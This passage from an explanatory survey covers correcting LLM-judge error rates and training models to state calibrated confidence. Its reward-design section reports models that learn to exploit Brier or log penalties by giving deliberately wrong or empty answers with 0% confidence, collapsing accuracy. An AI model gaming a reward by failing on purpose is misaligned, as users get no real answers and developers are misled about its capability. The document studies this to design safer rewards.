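Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which 50% of outputs in the new data were acceptable, while the share in the labelled set ranged from 25 to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator gave the correct rate across that range, because it uses the labelled set solely to estimate the judge's error rates. The other corrections also rely on the labelled set having the same share of acceptable outputs as the new data.

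This advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and a judge may well miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. In the original dataset, the judge accepted 90% of the unlabelled outputs. If those outputs came from a different model, the 90% could mean that only 70.6% of them are acceptable, or that 80% are acceptable, as before, and the judge rejects 35% of this model's bad outputs instead of 25%. Both explanations are consistent with the same verdicts, so only human labels for the new model can show which is right. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if the change comes from a feature that has been measured.

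Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a critique from May 2026, shows how badly shared error rates can distort a comparison between models. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
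|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction, further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts. PPI++ has the same problem if it shares labels between models. Fiedler proves that it is then unbiased only with a weight of 1/*J*, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

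Even with separate labels, PPI++ overstated the lead, though it got the direction right, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as another failure caused by a poor judge, but it could also be the result of an unlucky labelled sample. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, and an unrepresentative sample would shift its estimate whichever judge was used.

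Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model with a confidence interval, along with the difference in *J* between the models, before trusting shared error rates. This check would have given clear warning in the biology test, but not on maths questions, where the interval for the difference included zero. Shared rates still gave Gemma a significant deficit of 8.9 points there, although the two models were practically equal. The check also requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving in labels from sharing rates.

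### When human labels alone do better

For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, human labels alone are more precise whenever ρ² is below 0.5. If the judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% for ρ² to pass 0.5 when half the outputs are acceptable, 89% when 80% are, and 93% when 90% are. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena passed this threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini passed it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

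In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues made a broader comparison. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B. Without the judge, the same precision would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but correcting them took four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. GPT-5.5 is right about 80% of the time, so a judge can be right on most verdicts by accepting most of its answers, even if it isn't good at finding the wrong ones.

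These results overstate the judge's usefulness by assuming that its verdicts are free and that an ideal mix of labelled answers can be found at no cost. But they also understate it, because Choi and colleagues considered only the Rogan–Gladen correction. With a random labelled set, maximum likelihood or PPI++ would do at least as well in large samples as the human labels alone. The reasons to leave out the judge are then that a weak one adds too little to justify its cost, or that there are too few labels to estimate its weight.

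Choi and colleagues also used the model's stated confidence to get a more accurate estimate from the same number of human labels. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by confidence, had a set number of randomly chosen answers checked in each group, and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the confidence is uncalibrated, as long as it separates answers that are more often right from those that are more often wrong. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Getting the same improvement from simple random sampling would take roughly a quarter more labels. Checking the same number of answers in every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the labels went to small groups.

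## Can models be trained to report calibrated numbers?

The usual reward for a correct answer ignores the model's stated confidence. A developer can make the reward depend on that confidence too, but a badly chosen formula can reward the model for deliberately giving wrong answers.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence, then

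reward = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²

Take an answer that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

If a model states probability *s* for an answer whose true probability of being right is *p*, its expected reward is *p*² − (*s* − *p*)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting.

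A model could also avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "unknown" to a question that has an answer, and stating 0% confidence. But its reward would be 0. If it instead gives an answer with probability *p* of being right and states that probability, it earns *p*² on average, which is 0.36 for a 60% chance and 0.01 for a 10% chance. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

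Training a model to report calibrated confidence without losing accuracy depends on also rewarding correct answers. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues applied this penalty alone to a model already trained for accuracy. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its Brier score was perfect and its accuracy was zero.

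The size of the penalty also matters. If the developer multiplies it by *k*, an honest answer scores *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.12, and deliberate failure scores higher whenever the chance is below 50%. The largest *k* that avoids this problem is 1. A penalty based on the log score is worse, because deliberate failure scores higher whenever the chance is below about 65%.

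Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on questions about short texts, some of which lacked the relevant passages:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
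| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two unsafe rewards reduced accuracy the most, in relative terms, on hard questions, where a model gains most by giving up. On a set of difficult maths problems, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. Damani and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they used a log penalty with a 7-billion-parameter model on similar texts. But their test questions all came with the relevant passages, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only on harder questions.

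A reward that is safe in theory can still cause problems in training. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards that punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In most of their tests, rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. One of these rewards penalises overstating a 60% chance by 20 points twice as much as understating it by 20. Deliberately failing never earns a model more under this reward, yet accuracy on the easiest of the difficult maths problems was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward.

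### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They then tested it on other HotpotQA questions and on six sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUC |
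|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model's ECE equalled its error rate on both kinds of test, as it would if the model always stated about 100% confidence. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other sets it roughly halved the calibration error, to 0.21, which is still large. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to a question from those sets, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

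The pattern was similar after training on 15,000 maths problems. RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the correctness reward. When Damani and colleagues showed the model 500 examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty before RLCR began, the ECE on other subjects fell to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, about 7 points below RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer but then wrote an arbitrary number in the answer space. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

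RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but this step explains little of the improvement. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, while the model trained for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when it wrote one.

### Training on a model's own success rate

Instead of being rewarded for good confidence, a model can be fine-tuned on the confidence it should have stated. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then fine-tuned it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The method needs an answer key because, despite what the title suggests, agreement among the answers isn't enough to set the target. If the model gives the same wrong answer all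 ten times, the target is 5%.

Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The test failed, with the AUC of stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. In hindsight, the rule was the cause. It left 1,107 questions, 963 of them with a confidence target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

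Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. On 1,000 new ones, the AUC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled, stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as in the failed version, which suggests that the wrong answers in the training data didn't cause the drop.

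The successful model stated 5% confidence on about half of the questions and was right on 22.3% of them. It stated 95% on the other half and was right on 77.1%. Its average confidence therefore almost equals its accuracy, but its individual forecasts are too extreme, with an ECE of about 0.18. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to sort its answers into likely and unlikely ones in a single attempt, but not that it can learn graded probabilities. The experiment needs repeating because Cacioli changed the method after seeing the first result and ran it on one model with one random seed.

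Later work on larger models gives some support to the lesson about low-confidence examples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same shortage in reinforcement learning. The three models they examined stated less than 50% in fewer than one response in 20, even though many of their answers were wrong. In this kind of training, a model can learn only from the numbers it states. For example, a model might state 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 60% in the other, when the true chance is 60%. By the paper's formula, the push towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two numbers equally often.

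They therefore fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning begins. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60%. The training uses equal numbers of responses for every target value. It teaches confidence on all responses but reasoning only on the correct ones, a precaution that Cacioli's experiment lacked. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on maths:

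| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Other subjects, accuracy | Other subjects, ECE | Other subjects, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.23 |

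The combination was the best calibrated, and the preliminary fine-tuning also improved four other reinforcement-learning methods. But always stating the model's average accuracy on the other subjects would score about 0.25 on those subjects. Only the combination does better than that among the versions in the table.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use success rates to correct overconfidence from a different kind of training, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution or other feedback. That extra information justifies the copy's high confidence, but the model learns to express the same confidence without the information. Zhang and colleagues replace the stated confidence with the model's own success rate and change nothing else that the model learns from the copy. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one version of this training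 left the model 12.9 points overconfident. With the replacement, it was 3.3 points underconfident, and its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Their claim that the original training causes severe overconfidence is harder to support. That training raised average confidence in all eight of their comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank every time. They also argue that rewards like RLCR's reduce accuracy too much. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the tasks they trained on, and in Wang and colleagues' test it was slightly more accurate than the correctness reward.

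Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues extended their analysis to models with 32 billion, which is probably still far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

The methods described so far train a model's stated confidence. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead work on the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. They attribute the loss of calibration to *preference collapse*, in which a model trained on people's choices gives nearly all of the probability to the preferred response, even if people were divided. In their account, the same thing then happens on exam questions, where the model gives nearly all of the probability to one letter, whether or not it is correct.

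Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) aims to improve calibration by training the finished assistant on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the log loss of the correct letter. A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy on similar questions but harms calibration. To limit this harm, RCFT repeatedly sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and trains the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy.

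| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

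CFT improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and the models did about as well as before in tests of general helpfulness. These results fit the preference-collapse explanation but don't test it, since log loss would correct overconfidence from any source.

CFT's lead over temperature scaling also depends on the measure. The ECE in the table covers only the chosen answer. When Xiao and colleagues included the probabilities of all four letters, temperature scaling had the lower error for every model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that neither method had trained on, CFT was clearly better for two models, and the two methods were close for the other two.

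RCFT was 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on questions like those in its training data, but the two were within 1.4 points of each other on ARC-Challenge. Much of the extra accuracy therefore seems specific to the training sets.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theory in which a model above a certain accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. This limit can't apply generally to confidence in the chosen answer, because a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. The trade-off is better understood as a result of training. RCFT reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated when trained with only the loss on questions and answers. With only the calibration penalty, it drifted to random guessing, which is perfectly calibrated because confidence and accuracy are both 25%.

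### Does calibration survive later training?

Developers often keep training a model after release, and users fine-tune open models, which can make the models' stated confidence less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, before and after fine-tuning on other material. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.147, and the paper's gentler method raised it by 0.091. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a confidence score's usefulness could drop sharply from one pass through the training data to the next.

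The choice of training answers may affect accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the published solutions to a set of school maths problems cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning it on its own solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%.

Corrections fitted after training become outdated in the same way. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studied confidence cutoffs, which are set so that the answers above the cutoff include the correct one a target share of the time. As three families of models learned one task after another, this share fell below its target before accuracy dropped. Methods for preserving accuracy didn't prevent this, but recalculating the cutoff from stored examples after each round of training typically brought the share back to within two percentage points of the target.

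None of this shows how long calibration lasts in a model deliberately trained to be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues report that their method prevents "calibration forgetting" when a model learns new tasks. But the method keeps measuring the model's success rate and correcting its confidence during that training, so the result is little evidence of what happens after the measurements and corrections stop.

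### Training compared with later correction

Unlike recalibration, retraining requires the model's weights, which rules out nearly all users of commercial models.

| Method | Access needed | Data used | Can it improve the ranking of answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of stated confidence | Past numbers | Often a few hundred known outcomes | No |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Model weights | 3,000 questions with answers | Yes |
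| RLCR | Model weights and enough computing power for reinforcement learning | 15,000–20,000 questions with checkable answers | Yes |

Presenting a model's answer as the user's can lower the model's confidence without any labels, and rescaling can occasionally be done without them too. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", and it chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. They added a constant to each answer's log probability so that the model chose each about a third of the time on unlabelled practice problems. Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The correction removed a bias that had hidden information already in the scores, and it worked because Yan and colleagues knew how common each answer should be.

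When the reported numbers contain nothing useful, rescaling has little to work with. The HotpotQA model trained only for correctness stated about 100% every time, so the most that recalibration could do is replace that with a constant 63%, its accuracy. The table compares this constant with RLCR and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, which Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the model's answers were right:

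| Source of confidence | Brier score, HotpotQA | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for correctness, as stated | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same model, constant 63% (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Separate classifier | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, reporting the constant for every answer achieves most of RLCR's improvement. RLCR also gives different numbers to good and bad answers, which matters more on the unfamiliar sets, where the classifier did no better than the constant. But this advantage isn't dependable. After training on maths, RLCR scored 0.28 on other subjects, close to the 0.29 that a constant equal to the correctness-trained model's maths accuracy would have scored.

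Training probably brings out information that was already in the model. Before Gemma was fine-tuned, Cacioli could predict whether its answers were right with an AUC of up to 0.837 from its internal activity, but only 0.554 from its stated confidence. Recalibration can't recover that information, but it can correct the stated numbers after fine-tuning. Replacing the fine-tuned Gemma's 95% with 77% and its 5% with 22% would lower its Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.17.
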